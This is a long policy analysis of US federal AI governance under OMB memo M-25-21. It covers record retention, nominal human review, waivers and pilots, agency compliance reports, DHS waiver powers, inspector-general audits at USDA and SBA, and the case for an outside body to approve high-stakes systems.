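- the version of the model, the threshold and the main factors behind the score;
- any summary or recommendation that the investigator saw;
- the investigator's reasons, and the documents she opened;
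- the notice sent to the claimant.

Agencies might not keep all of this. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) says that using AI does not in itself create a federal record. Whether material counts as a record depends on how the agency uses it, for example whether staff rely on it for a decision, circulate it or save it in an agency system. Agencies must keep records for set periods but may delete anything that is not a record.

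Applied to the fraud case, the guidance would probably work like this:

| Material | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A score saved in the case system and used to stop a payment | A record |
| An AI summary used to write the decision | A record, but possibly "intermediary," so the agency could destroy it once the decision exists |
| A chatbot answer that the investigator never used | Not a record |
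| A vendor's standard commercial model | Not a record |

The summary is the greatest worry, because the agency could have deleted it before the woman appealed. If it left out her letter about her move, that omission might explain the whole mistake. The guidance also has a category of "transitory" records, which agencies need for less than 180 days and can destroy when no longer needed. That category excludes anything required to meet a legal or financial obligation, so it should not cover evidence for an appeal.

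The National Archives leaves most of these judgments to each agency, but its guidance supports keeping more records. Agencies' retention policies must protect the rights of people affected by their decisions. For example, an agency may require staff to save the prompts they used to search for documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act. A benefits agency could likewise require investigators to save prompts and summaries in the claim file. It should also have its vendor preserve old versions of the model, since a later version might give the same claim a different score.

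Clear instructions are important because so many employees now use AI tools. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) cites an official who said that government-wide AI deals had over 3.4 million users in May. Many of those users will have to decide for themselves whether a chat was just for their own convenience or part of an official decision.

### Signs that a review exists only on paper

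The time spent on each case is the easiest thing to check. An investigator who approves 400 suspensions in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each, including the time it takes to open the file. Some checks take only seconds, such as confirming that a license is valid, so the agency should compare the logs with how long a careful reviewer needs for the same task. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers spent a median of 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 without one, so they don't seem to have spent extra time checking the advice.

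A near-zero reversal rate is suspicious if tests show that the system is often wrong. At the fraud model's 0.80 threshold, 59 of every 100 people flagged are honest. If investigators reverse only one of those 100 flags, at least 58 honest people are left without payments.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high reversal rate does not prove that oversight is good. If 59 of 100 fraud flags were wrong, an investigator who reversed 59 at random would have the right total, but she would clear about 24 fraudulent cases and leave about 24 honest people without payments. Someone has to reread a sample of her cases to find such errors.

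If hundreds of files contain the same sentence, or the reasons only repeat the AI's summary, the investigator probably did not reach her own conclusion. Which files she receives is also worth checking, because even an excellent investigator can't correct a case that the software never sends her. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers.

Reviewers also need the freedom to disagree with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure how many cases staff complete. Rambjer describes how Swedish caseworkers must record a reason when they depart from a program recommendation. These records are useful evidence, but tired staff will probably agree more often if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a paragraph. An agency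 could ask for a short reason in both cases.

A low number of appeals is weak evidence that decisions are correct. People may not know how to appeal, may fear the consequences, or may never see the notice, as happened with Michigan's unemployment system. An appeal is a weaker safeguard if the investigator who made the decision also hears it. And if 200 people win their appeals because they had only moved house, but the model keeps flagging people who move at the same rate, the agency is correcting individual cases without fixing the system.

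## Waivers, pilots and shutting down systems that do not comply

Suppose the agency has tested the fraud model and trained its investigators but has not finished the impact assessment. It can still run the model if its Chief AI Officer waives the assessment or certifies a limited pilot. Otherwise, M-25-21 requires the agency to stop using the model. Agencies have reported very few waivers, though several had not finished their safeguards by the April 2026 deadline.

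### When an agency may waive a safeguard

A waiver excuses a specific AI application, or one component of it, from one or more of the minimum practices. Under Vought's memorandum, the Chief AI Officer must base the decision on a risk assessment of that system in its context and put it in writing. There are two permitted grounds:

- meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall;
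- meeting it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations."

The officer consults other relevant officials but can't delegate the decision. The officer must certify every year that the waiver is still valid, reassess it if conditions change significantly, and report its scope, justification and supporting evidence to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it. The agency must also publish a summary with the justification, as far as law and policy allow, or state publicly that it has no active waivers.

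If an agency keeps systems out of its public inventory, OMB still requires it to publish how many of them have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each. This applies even to the Defense Department, which does not have to publish an inventory.

The first ground fits a camera that helps rescuers spot people in the water. If its independent review is unfinished, people could die if the agency switches it off until a reviewer is free. The second might fit software that finds damaged houses after a hurricane, when families need aid before anyone could finish a full impact assessment.

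The fraud model is a harder case. It normally catches about 1,500 frauds in two months, but if the agency paused it for that long, staff could go back to the old checklist. If the checklist catches 85 percent of fraud and the model 90 percent, the pause would let through only about 83 more frauds, worth roughly $167,000 at $2,000 each. The model's director might argue that the pause would cripple fraud detection, but a loss of that size, though real, is hardly an unacceptable impediment to critical operations.

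Being late doesn't justify a waiver either. Under M-24-10, agencies could also get an extension of the December 2024 deadline, and the inventory showed which systems had one, according to the CIO Council. M-25-21 has no extensions, so an agency that needs two more weeks to comply is supposed to pause the system unless it qualifies for a waiver or a pilot.

### Pilots

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it meets four conditions:

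1. It is limited in scale and duration.
2. The Chief AI Officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
3. When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
4. The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

M-25-21 sets no maximum number of people or months for a limited pilot. Suppose the agency tries the fraud model for three months in a region with 5 percent of its claims. The model would score about 12,500 claims and, at the 0.60 threshold, flag about 620 honest people. If investigators stopped payments because of those flags, the pilot could leave hundreds of people short of rent. The agency could avoid this by keeping the scores from investigators until the pilot ends.

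Pilots also leave less of a public record, because an agency can list one without stating whether it has tested the system.

### Stopping a system

If neither exception applies, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality." The rest of the computer system can stay on. The benefits agency could disable the fraud scores and keep the software that stores claims and sends payments. It could restore the scores once the model complies.

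M-25-21 doesn't tell agencies what to do about decisions a system influenced before it was shut down. At the 0.60 threshold, the fraud model flags more than 1,100 claims a week. Turning it off protects future claimants but doesn't help people whose payments have already stopped. A safe shutdown should include finding those cases and having an investigator read them.

The memorandum also sets no penalty for an agency that keeps a non-compliant system running. OMB can demand the records, but the agency is largely responsible for enforcing its own duty to stop using the system.

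### What agencies reported in April 2026

After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The statements of those that replied did not always match their inventories:

| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All practices were in place, and any use that fell short had been paused or stopped | One high-impact use, which removes personal information from documents |
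| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Answers on safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others moved back to development or retired |
| State | It had decommissioned nothing | One former high-impact pilot retired; no information on appeals for the other two high-impact uses |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring still in progress and no completed independent review |
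| General Services Administration | It had not had to stop any use | No risk levels for any use |

Veterans Affairs had by far the most work to do, and its update is the most substantial of these. The completed answers give an auditor 90 sets of statements to check, though they do not prove that the safeguards work.

The Labor Department's claim is harder to assess because its earlier inventory did not give risk levels. A reader can't tell whether the department ever had other high-impact uses or which ones it paused. NASA's entry contradicts its assurance. If NASA's system was in full use, the agency should have stopped it or granted a waiver for the missing review.

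Other agencies, including the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency, relied partly on new labels. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses.

The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services (HHS) neither replied nor posted updates. HHS's silence matters less because neither of its two high-impact uses had been deployed yet.

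Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. FedScoop reported that OMB had already postponed the public inventories to January because of an earlier shutdown, but kept the April deadline for the safeguards. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that a shutdown was no excuse, since "people knew this deadline was coming up." A shutdown might reasonably excuse a late web page, but the rule required agencies to stop using non-compliant systems, and an agency too short of staff to assess a system has more reason to pause it.

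### Homeland Security and Justice after the deadline

FedScoop found that Homeland Security's July update filled in most of the missing answers for its high-impact uses. But the update did not make clear whether the safeguards were in place during the three months after the deadline, or whether staff had kept using the systems while they completed the work.

The update also took some systems outside the rules. Without giving a reason, ICE changed its License Plate Capture and Analysis tool from deployed to pilot and deleted the answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress." The department had reported that the tool became operational in September 2025. M-25-21 exempts pilots "for a proposed AI use case," which poorly describes a tool that staff have used for months. ICE may have cut the tool back to a small trial, but the inventory contained no evidence of this.

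The department retired four uses, three of them high-impact. They included Hurricane Score, a flight-risk rating ICE had used since February 2019, and a Coast Guard system for spotting people in distress in the water. Retirement is a lawful way to comply, and it may have been the best one for Hurricane Score. The effect of retiring the Coast Guard system depends on what crews use instead. If the tool helped them find people and nothing replaced it, a temporary waiver might have been safer.

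Much less is known about the Justice Department. Before the deadline, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, and the bureau was still working on fail-safes and monitoring, according to MeriTalk, a trade news site. Other parts of the department with high-impact uses reported similar delays. The FBI was still within the rules at that point because, as Biometric Update explains, agencies could keep running existing systems while they prepared.

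The Justice Department does not appear to have published a later update, so the public record does not show whether the FBI finished the assessments, stopped using the systems or kept using them without the assessments.

### Why agencies report so few waivers

The clearest example of a waiver in FedScoop's survey involves a tool that the Energy Department uses at Los Alamos National Laboratory to search documents for lessons learned. The department's Chief AI Officer waived independent review of the tool and reported the waiver to OMB. But the department also classified the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver.

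There are some good reasons for the low number of waivers. The two grounds for granting one are narrow, and an agency that has finished its safeguards or shut down its unfinished systems has nothing to waive. Several of the practices also have built-in exceptions, such as the requirement to offer appeals "when appropriate." The Transportation Security Administration began using its screening tool Answer Engine on June 11 and said that an appeal process was not applicable. If that is correct, the agency needs no waiver. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the tool could contribute to someone being detained or prevented from traveling. If he is right, the agency used a one-line answer to avoid a decision that should have required a risk assessment and a public justification.

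An official who wants to avoid attention will rarely choose a waiver, because it requires a written assessment, a report to OMB, a published justification and yearly renewal. A pilot requires the Chief AI Officer's certification, which the agency does not have to publish. Classifying a system as "not high-impact" may not require a written reason.

Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, makes a similar argument about classification in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. Her example is the surveillance towers that alert border agents to people, vehicles and animals. Homeland Security judged the towers not high-impact because the AI "merely alerts to the presence" of something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where agents go.

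That is persuasive about the towers, but her broader argument that nobody can act independently of an AI output after seeing it goes too far. People in experiments often reject AI advice, even when it is good, and her reasoning would require full safeguards for almost any tool an official consults.

Some waivers may also be undisclosed. FedScoop found that most agencies do not mention waivers in their inventory entries, although M-25-21 requires an agency to announce publicly if it has none. Bowman's colleague Quinn Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach. An increase would not necessarily be bad, because a well-explained waiver gives the public more to examine than a system that an agency has quietly relabeled.

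### Distinguishing compliance from new labels

A change in an inventory can reflect a real improvement or just a different label. The evidence that would settle the matter is mostly inside the agency:

| Change in the inventory | Legitimate explanation | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed to pilot | The agency cut the system back to a small trial | The Chief AI Officer's certification, the end date, and the number of users before and after |
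| Deployed to development | Staff stopped using it on real cases | Usage logs and the date on which access ended |
| High-impact to not high-impact | The first label was wrong, or the use changed | A dated explanation of how staff use the output |
| Deployed to retired | The agency shut it down | The shutdown date and what replaced it |
| "In progress" to "yes" | Staff finished the work | The dated assessment, the reviewer's comments and the signed risk acceptance |

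Dates are the most useful part of this evidence. Suppose an official signed the fraud model's risk acceptance on June 10, but the logs show that investigators used the scores throughout April and May. Unless the agency had a waiver or a valid pilot, it was out of compliance for more than two months, even if it answered "yes" to every question in its July inventory.

An agency's completed answer can also contain little information. Homeland Security reported that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" for the face-matching app Mobile Fortify but gave no results, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. Auditors found that the IRS inconsistently tracked data-quality checks for high-impact models, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

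Blank fields also require caution. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register, lists an appeal process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses. Some of the other 429 may also have one. Some were not in full use, so agencies did not have to answer, and the register treats an empty field as "not stated" rather than as a violation.

### Homeland Security's power to waive its own prohibitions

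A revised Homeland Security directive on AI took effect in September 2026. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the department's Chief AI Officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on particular uses, as long as the waiver is "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy."

The directive revises one from January 2025. It still bars improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of people, and improper predictions of their emotional state or future behavior. The 2025 version also prohibited improper profiling and targeting people in retaliation for exercising their constitutional rights, according to CDO Magazine.

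Bowman told FedScoop that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He objected that the officer could lift a ban without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without notice to Congress or the public, and with no expiration date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted that requiring the officer to follow law and policy would help much, because she expects a capable officer could write a justification that explains away any conflict.

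The requirement has some force because M-25-21 is government-wide policy. If the officer waived the impact assessment for a high-impact tool, the waiver would still need one of the two permitted grounds, a yearly certification, a report to OMB and a public summary. But M-25-21 has no list of prohibited uses and no procedure for waiving a prohibition. The critics' objection is therefore strongest for the department's own bans, which the officer could apparently waive without any of those checks.

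Exceptions to procedural rules can be sensible. M-25-21 gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that has to act too quickly to wait for a person's approval. A department that handles disasters and border security will encounter other situations its lawyers did not foresee, and a written exception is better than an official quietly ignoring the rule.

The case for allowing waivers is much weaker for the bans. The surveillance ban covers only "improper" monitoring, so a proper search for missing people after a flood would not need a waiver. The officer can't waive the ban for unlawful uses. A waiver would therefore matter only for monitoring that is lawful but improper, and it is hard to think of an operational reason to permit that.

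The word "improper" may be a bigger loophole than the waiver, because an official who decides that a surveillance program is proper doesn't need a waiver and may leave no public record of the decision. The department's chief privacy officer used to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, but now has to ensure only that it complies with them.

These questions apply to a $125 million contract that ICE awarded to Thomson Reuters Special Services the same month. According to FedScoop's *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (2026), the service will let ICE monitor a million people and try to identify crime and fraud before they happen. In its market research, ICE mentioned court records, social media posts, and travel and location data. The plan predates the new directive, since another company, CACI, provided a similar service from September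 2020 to March 2025. More than 50 companies responded to the first inquiry, but ICE received only one offer.

If the service uses AI for this work, ICE will have to presume that the AI is high-impact, because M-25-21's list of such uses includes crime forecasting, social media monitoring and location tracking in law enforcement. ICE told FedScoop that it would check any AI the company uses against the directive. Asked about safeguards against misuse, a department spokesperson declined to discuss "law enforcement sensitive methods." There is no public evidence that the Chief AI Officer has granted a waiver for the contract, and ICE may conclude that it doesn't need one.

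### What a defensible waiver record contains

M-25-21 requires a waiver to have a scope, a justification and evidence, but an agency could supply each in a single sentence. A good record would let someone outside the program check whether the waiver was necessary and whether it has ended. The table applies this to the rescue camera, with invented figures.

| Part of the record | Weak version | Defensible version |
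|---|---|---|
| Scope | "The search system" | Version 3 of the detection software, on 12 helicopters, for rescues at sea |
| Practice waived | "Certain requirements" | Independent review only; testing, training and monitoring continue |
| Ground | "Operational need" | Stopping the software until the review is complete would increase the risk to people in the water |
| Evidence | "Experts support continued use" | In trials, crews found 46 of 50 floating dummies with the software and 35 without it |
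| Substitute protection | "Human oversight" | Crews keep searching by eye, and a supervisor examines every missed person each week |
| Consultation | "Relevant officials" | Signed comments from the safety and privacy offices, including any disagreement |
| End | "Until further notice" | September 30, or sooner if crews find fewer than 40 dummies in a monthly drill |

M-25-21 does not require waivers to have an end date, but one is still worth including because yearly certification can become routine, whereas someone has to justify a waiver again once it expires. The record should also include the reviewer's name and the review's start date. Otherwise the agency could use the waiver to avoid the review altogether.

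The public summary can omit flight patterns and technical weaknesses and still list the waived practice, the grounds for the waiver, the substitute protection and the end date. If the agency later wanted to use the same software to find boats carrying migrants, it would need a new assessment. The trials showed that the camera helps crews rescue people, but an independent review is still needed when its output could lead to people being detained.

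## Review from outside the agency

Nobody outside the agency has to approve the fraud model before it starts scoring claims. The people who classify the model, review it, accept its risks and waive its safeguards all work for the agency that wants to use it. Several outside bodies can examine the model, but usually only after it is in use, and those that examine it most closely can only recommend changes.

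### What each outside body can see and compel

| Body | What it sees | When | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB | Compliance plans, inventories and waivers; other records on request | Yearly, within 30 days for a waiver, or whenever it asks | Reports and records; it sets the rules but does not approve systems |
| Chief AI Officer Council | Whatever its members share | No set point | Nothing |
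| GAO | Records and officials at almost any agency | Usually after a system is in use | Access to records, but not changes |
| Inspector general | Records and staff of one agency | At any time, but usually after launch | Agency records and, by subpoena, contractors' documents, but not changes |
| Congress | Testimony, required reports, auditors' findings | Usually after a problem becomes public | Testimony and documents, new laws, limits on spending |
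| Courts | Evidence in a particular case | After someone sues | Disclosure, and orders to change or stop a practice |

Suppose an inspector general discovers that an agency's fraud model is stopping payments to thousands of honest people. She can demand the model's error rates and publish them, but the agency's fraud director can legally keep the model running. A judge could order the director to stop using it, but only if someone sues, and a claimant who has never heard of the model is unlikely to sue.

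Publicity has some effect. The IRS issued a new inventory policy after GAO's review, and Veterans Affairs brought its patient safety center into decisions about AI after its inspector general's warning. In both cases, though, staff had already been using the tools for some time when the auditors arrived.

### How OMB checks compliance

Under Vought's memorandum, OMB can use the inventory, direct requests or "periodic accountability reviews" to ask an agency to prove that it has carried out the minimum practices. The memorandum doesn't specify how often those reviews take place or require OMB to publish the results. OMB learns of a waiver only after the Chief AI Officer has granted it.

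M-25-21 gives OMB two jobs that can conflict. OMB is supposed to check the safeguards, but it also tells agencies to "cut down on bureaucratic bottlenecks" and adopt AI faster. It may therefore be slow to make an agency switch off a popular system.

Some evidence suggests that OMB does not press agencies hard even on simple duties. GAO reported in May 2026 that the Small Business Administration (SBA) had published its first AI inventory that March, although the reporting requirements go back to 2020. A missing inventory is about the easiest failure for OMB to notice. SBA officials could not determine why the agency had not published earlier inventories, citing poor documentation and staff turnover. OMB may have complained in private, but if it did, SBA still took years to publish one.

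OMB's guidance has gaps too. For a March 2026 report, GAO asked a panel of 12 experts about the difficulties of protecting privacy when using AI, and selected 10 difficulties that OMB could reasonably address. OMB's guidance gave direction on two, workforce skills and expanding AI systems with privacy protections in place, but did not fully address the other eight. It also did not specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider when they write their policies. GAO made two recommendations, and OMB provided no comments on the draft report.

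### The Chief AI Officer Council

OMB chairs the council, whose members are the Chief AI Officers of the two dozen largest agencies and representatives of the White House science office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and any other agencies OMB chooses. M-25-21 directs the council to "coordinate the development and use of AI" across agencies, which includes helping them comply, and to develop and promote "shared templates, formats, technical resources, and exemplary uses."

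M-25-21 does not give the council power to approve or block a system, overturn a classification or demand an agency's records. Even with those powers, the council would be unlikely to judge systems neutrally, because most of its members are responsible for promoting AI in their own agencies. An officer who voted against another department's fraud model might expect a vote against her own in return. The council is due to end in April 2030 unless OMB extends it.

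The council's templates can still be useful. The Department of Agriculture has promised to adopt the form the council developed for AI impact assessments. If 20 agencies fill in the same form, an auditor can compare their answers much more easily. GAO also suggested using the council as a forum for agencies to share ways of protecting privacy.

### Whether anyone reviews systems before use

No US body appears to review individual high-stakes systems across agencies before staff start using them. The best evidence is GAO's September 2025 survey of the government's AI rules, which lists 94 requirements from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. That total is a poor measure of supervision because it includes duties such as running a scholarship program and funding research institutes.

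GAO also described ten executive branch groups that oversee or advise on federal AI. Most advise the president or coordinate research, but two deal somewhat more directly with agencies' own systems. The General Services Administration's AI Center of Excellence advises agencies on buying and using AI, and a subcommittee on machine learning reports each year on the status of unclassified AI applications. GAO does not describe any of the ten as examining a particular system before use. The Chief AI Officer Council, which is not among the ten, has no power to do so either.

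Some narrower reviews happen in advance. FedRAMP, a government-wide program, assesses the security of cloud services that agencies buy. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices, including some with AI, before hospitals can use them. But FedRAMP would not test how many honest claimants the fraud model flags, and the FDA would not review the model because it is not a medical device.

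### What became of GAO's recommendations

In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies. As of July 2025, three agencies had implemented four of them, and in April 2026 GAO's tracking page still listed the other 31 as open. In 15 of the open recommendations, GAO told an agency to complete its AI inventory and bring it into line with the instructions, so GAO had not confirmed any corrections of this kind.

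These figures probably understate what agencies have done, because most of the notes on the page date from 2024. One recommendation to OMB is open partly because, as of May 2024, OMB had not given agencies a template for their compliance plans. The nearly identical headings in the 2025 plans suggest that it has since done so. Another recommendation is addressed to the US Agency for International Development, which the administration has largely dismantled. Still, several departments promised to finish by about the end of 2024, and more than a year later an outsider could not tell from the page whether they had.

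GAO can ask Congress for help when an agency does not act. In October 2026, GAO published a review of AI at the Defense Department. Defense officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI uses as of February. GAO made new recommendations about staffing and who should settle disagreements over responsible use. It also recommended that Congress consider directing the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar issues. Congress can make them binding by passing a law, but it rarely has time to do that for a single system.

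### Missing authorizations at the Agriculture Department

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, a May 2026 inspection report from the U.S. Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General, covers the 82 operational AI uses in the department's 2024 inventory. The inspectors found that 73 of them went into operation without a security authorization, in which a senior official examines a system's controls, orders any changes and accepts the remaining risk. Two of the nine uses authorized beforehand lacked required documents.

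A missing authorization is a security failing because nobody had confirmed the system was protected against a data leak or tampering. It is not evidence that the system makes unfair decisions, and the count of 73 does not show how many of those systems affect anyone's benefits. M-25-21 treats security authorization and acceptance of AI risk as separate steps, so an agency needs both.

The inspectors also checked seven requirements of M-25-21:

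| Requirement | Deadline | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Name a Chief AI Officer | June 2, 2025 | Yes |
| Write a compliance plan | September 30, 2025 | Yes |
| Publish an AI strategy | September 30, 2025 | Yes |
| Publish an inventory | Every year | Yes |
| Update internal policies | December 29, 2025 | No |
| Write a generative AI policy | December 29, 2025 | No |
| Apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI | April 3, 2026 | No |

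The department had done what outsiders can most easily check, such as naming an official and posting a plan, but not the work that would protect someone applying for food benefits or a farm loan.

To check the classifications, the inspectors chose eight uses whose descriptions seemed to fit the definition of high-impact AI and asked for the supporting documents. The chief information officer's office had not performed or documented the reviews as required, even though these were the uses that most obviously needed them. Because the inspectors chose the eight by judgment rather than at random, the result can't be generalized to the other 74.

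Fieldwork ended in March, shortly before the deadline for the minimum practices. The department could have objected that the inspectors had looked too early, but in its reply of May 7 it agreed with all four recommendations:

| Recommendation | What the department promised | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the inventory up to date | A checklist for every technology purchase, which the Chief AI Officer or a delegate approves or denies | June 30, 2026 |
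| Make sure staff assess whether uses are high-impact | A department-wide rule requiring the council's template for all AI uses | September 30, 2026 |
| Update policies | A review of technology policies, with interim guidance if needed | December 31, 2026 |
| Assess risk and security before allowing AI on the network | A process for finding AI in new and already authorized systems, and reviewing their authorizations | December 31, 2026 |

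The purchase checklist is a clear improvement on the old method of asking owners once a year to report their own systems, but it would miss models that staff built themselves. GAO recommended in 2023 that the department correct its inventory, and the department expected to finish by December 2024. According to the inspectors' report, the department still could not show that the list was complete.

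The duty to stop using non-compliant high-impact AI had taken effect more than a month before the report came out, but none of USDA OIG's four recommendations is to identify such systems and pause them while the department writes its new rules. USDA OIG attributed the problems to the department putting AI adoption ahead of security and governance, but its recommendations allow the department to keep doing so for some months.

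### A disputed fraud pilot at the Small Business Administration

SBA backs loans to small businesses and ran several of the government's pandemic relief programs. On September 28, 2026, its inspector general published an advisory on the agency's progress with OMB's rules. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the advisory credited SBA with "initial steps" but found that it had not convened its AI governance board, more than a year after the deadline. SBA also had no finished AI strategy, no generative AI policy and no process for identifying high-impact uses.

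The inspector general paid particular attention to a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. SBA had not listed the program in its inventory. The advisory reads, "OIG believes this falls under OMB's definition of a high-impact use." SBA's managers told the auditors that the program did not qualify, even though its model could flag loans as fraudulent.

The pilot may be the one listed in contracting documents as "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp," which SBA bought from Palantir for $300,000 in January. In July, SBA (2026) announced that Palantir's software would help it flag anomalies, look for signs of coordinated schemes, speed up investigative leads and identify money obtained through false applications "for further action."

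The managers' view is defensible if investigators treat a flag only as a lead, collecting bank records and interviewing the borrower before anyone demands the money back. But a flag could also be the main reason for opening an investigation, and an investigation is serious for a small business even if it ends without charges.

The auditor has the stronger argument under the rules. M-25-21's list of presumed high-impact uses includes loans and "detection of fraudulent use or attempted use of government services." SBA could rebut the presumption in writing, or its Chief AI Officer could certify the program as an exempt pilot. But pilots belong in the inventory too, so SBA should have listed this one whether or not it was high-impact.

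SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations:

- finish the governance board's charter and convene the board;
- complete and publish the AI strategy and compliance plan;
- create a process for updating policies on technology, data, privacy and security;
- write a generative AI policy with safeguards;
- collect all AI uses across the agency, and update the inventory at least once a year;
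- develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

In SBA's reply, deputy chief information officer Douglas Robertson acknowledged that the agency had not completed every requirement and wrote that it was "actively working" on its governance and risk management. Managers also said they had spent the past year improving networks and cloud computing, which more advanced tools would need.

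SBA's agreement to a better process leaves the dispute about the pilot unresolved. The inspector general will close the recommendation once SBA shows that it has carried it out, but SBA could conceivably apply the new process and reach the same answer as before. SBA's Chief AI Officer could overrule the managers, but M-25-21 gives OMB no express power to change the label.

In May, the House Small Business Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require SBA to report each year on the benefits and risks of its AI, according to FedScoop. The reports could help lawmakers notice a pilot missing from SBA's inventory, but SBA would write them itself and could leave out the same systems it leaves out of the inventory.

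### The planned audit of Health and Human Services

HHS, which classified two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, is the next large department to face such a review. On July 2, 2026, its inspector general announced an audit of whether the department has set up AI governance that meets federal and departmental requirements. The announcement, *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (HHS OIG, 2026), mentions fraud detection and public health surveillance among the department's uses of AI.

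The stated objective is broad and does not specifically mention classification. If the auditors only check whether HHS has a board, a policy and a procedure, they could give it a good report without learning why so few of its systems are high-impact. They could learn much more by asking, as the Agriculture inspectors did, for the reasoning behind a sample of labels. The scholarship-scoring tool and the tools for reports about children would be good places to start.

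HHS OIG also describes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as one of the "Federal requirements" for the audit, although NIST published it as voluntary guidance. The auditors can reasonably use it as a benchmark, but HHS could object if they treat a departure from it as a violation.

### Civil-rights and consumer agencies

Some agencies have a different kind of authority because they enforce laws against discrimination and unfair business practices. In April 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Trade Commission, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division said in a joint statement that existing law applied to decisions made with automated systems. They also warned about unrepresentative data, models that nobody can inspect, and developers who do not understand how customers will use their products.

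President Biden's October 2023 executive order directed the Civil Rights Division to bring together the heads of federal civil-rights offices to discuss discrimination by automated systems. In April 2024, the Departments of Education, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, and Labor joined the pledge.

The joint statements created no new powers, and they would have done little for the woman whose disability payment stopped. The Federal Trade Commission and the consumer bureau mainly police businesses. They might pursue a vendor that lied about its model's accuracy, but they do not supervise a benefits agency's decisions. The employment commission hears discrimination complaints from federal workers and job applicants, so it could have examined a biased hiring tool. If the fraud model disadvantaged people with disabilities, the woman would normally complain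 to the benefits agency's own civil-rights office.

The coordination appears to have faded after President Trump rescinded the 2023 order. In April 2025, he ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing "disparate impact" rules, which cover practices that disadvantage a protected group without a good enough reason, whether or not anyone intended it. These rules are important for software because a model can unintentionally flag one group far more often than another. The antidiscrimination statutes remain in force, and people can still sue under many of them, but they can expect less help from the federal agencies that once promised to look for such cases together.

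### The case for an approving body

An alternative is to require an outside body to approve a high-stakes system before an agency uses it. Canada does this in a limited way, requiring Treasury Board approval for any system at the highest impact level. Several European countries have supervisory authorities with powers over public bodies.

An outside review body would act before anyone lost a payment. Its reviewers would not depend on the agency's fraud director for promotion. They would also see similar systems from many agencies, which no internal reviewer can do. A reviewer who had examined fraud models for loans, tax returns and disability benefits would know which error rates are achievable and which excuses are common, and would notice when two offices gave the same software different labels.

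Cost and delay depend mostly on how many systems the body has to review. Suppose each review takes 12 weeks of one person's time, and a reviewer works 46 weeks a year. The 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory would then require 5,340 weeks, or about 116 reviewers for a year. If Congress paid for only 20 reviewers, they would need almost six years. Agencies would face long waits, and the reviewers would come under pressure to approve systems they had barely examined. If the body reviewed only the 50 most dangerous systems, 13 people could do the work in about a year.

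People could die if a system like the rescue camera were delayed, so any approval rule would need an emergency exception, with the review to follow soon after.

Outside reviewers' lack of program knowledge is a more difficult problem. A reviewer who doesn't realize that a benefit law requires payment within a certain number of days could demand a safeguard that sounds sensible but leaves thousands of people waiting for money. Program staff would have to explain their work and respond to the reviewer's draft, which would help, but they would also have a strong incentive to describe the system favorably. The Food and Drug Administration manages to review specialized medical products from outside, though it has had decades to build its expertise.

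Officials might also treat approval as proof that a system is safe. The fraud director might stop checking error rates once an outside body had approved her system, so the approval should expire, as a good risk acceptance does.

A review body inside the executive branch would still answer to the president, whose administration may want agencies to move faster. Putting it in the Office of Management and Budget would make that conflict worse. Congress could give the body's head a fixed term and require the body to publish its decisions, which would at least make political pressure more visible.

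The two inspector general reports suggest that an outside reviewer would need access to contracts and technology records, and the power to overrule an agency that calls a system "not high-impact," before it is given the power to approve systems. An approving body can review only what agencies send it. SBA had left its fraud pilot off the inventory and did not consider it high-impact, so it would not have submitted the pilot for approval. Agriculture could not produce the reviews it would have needed to identify which systems to submit.

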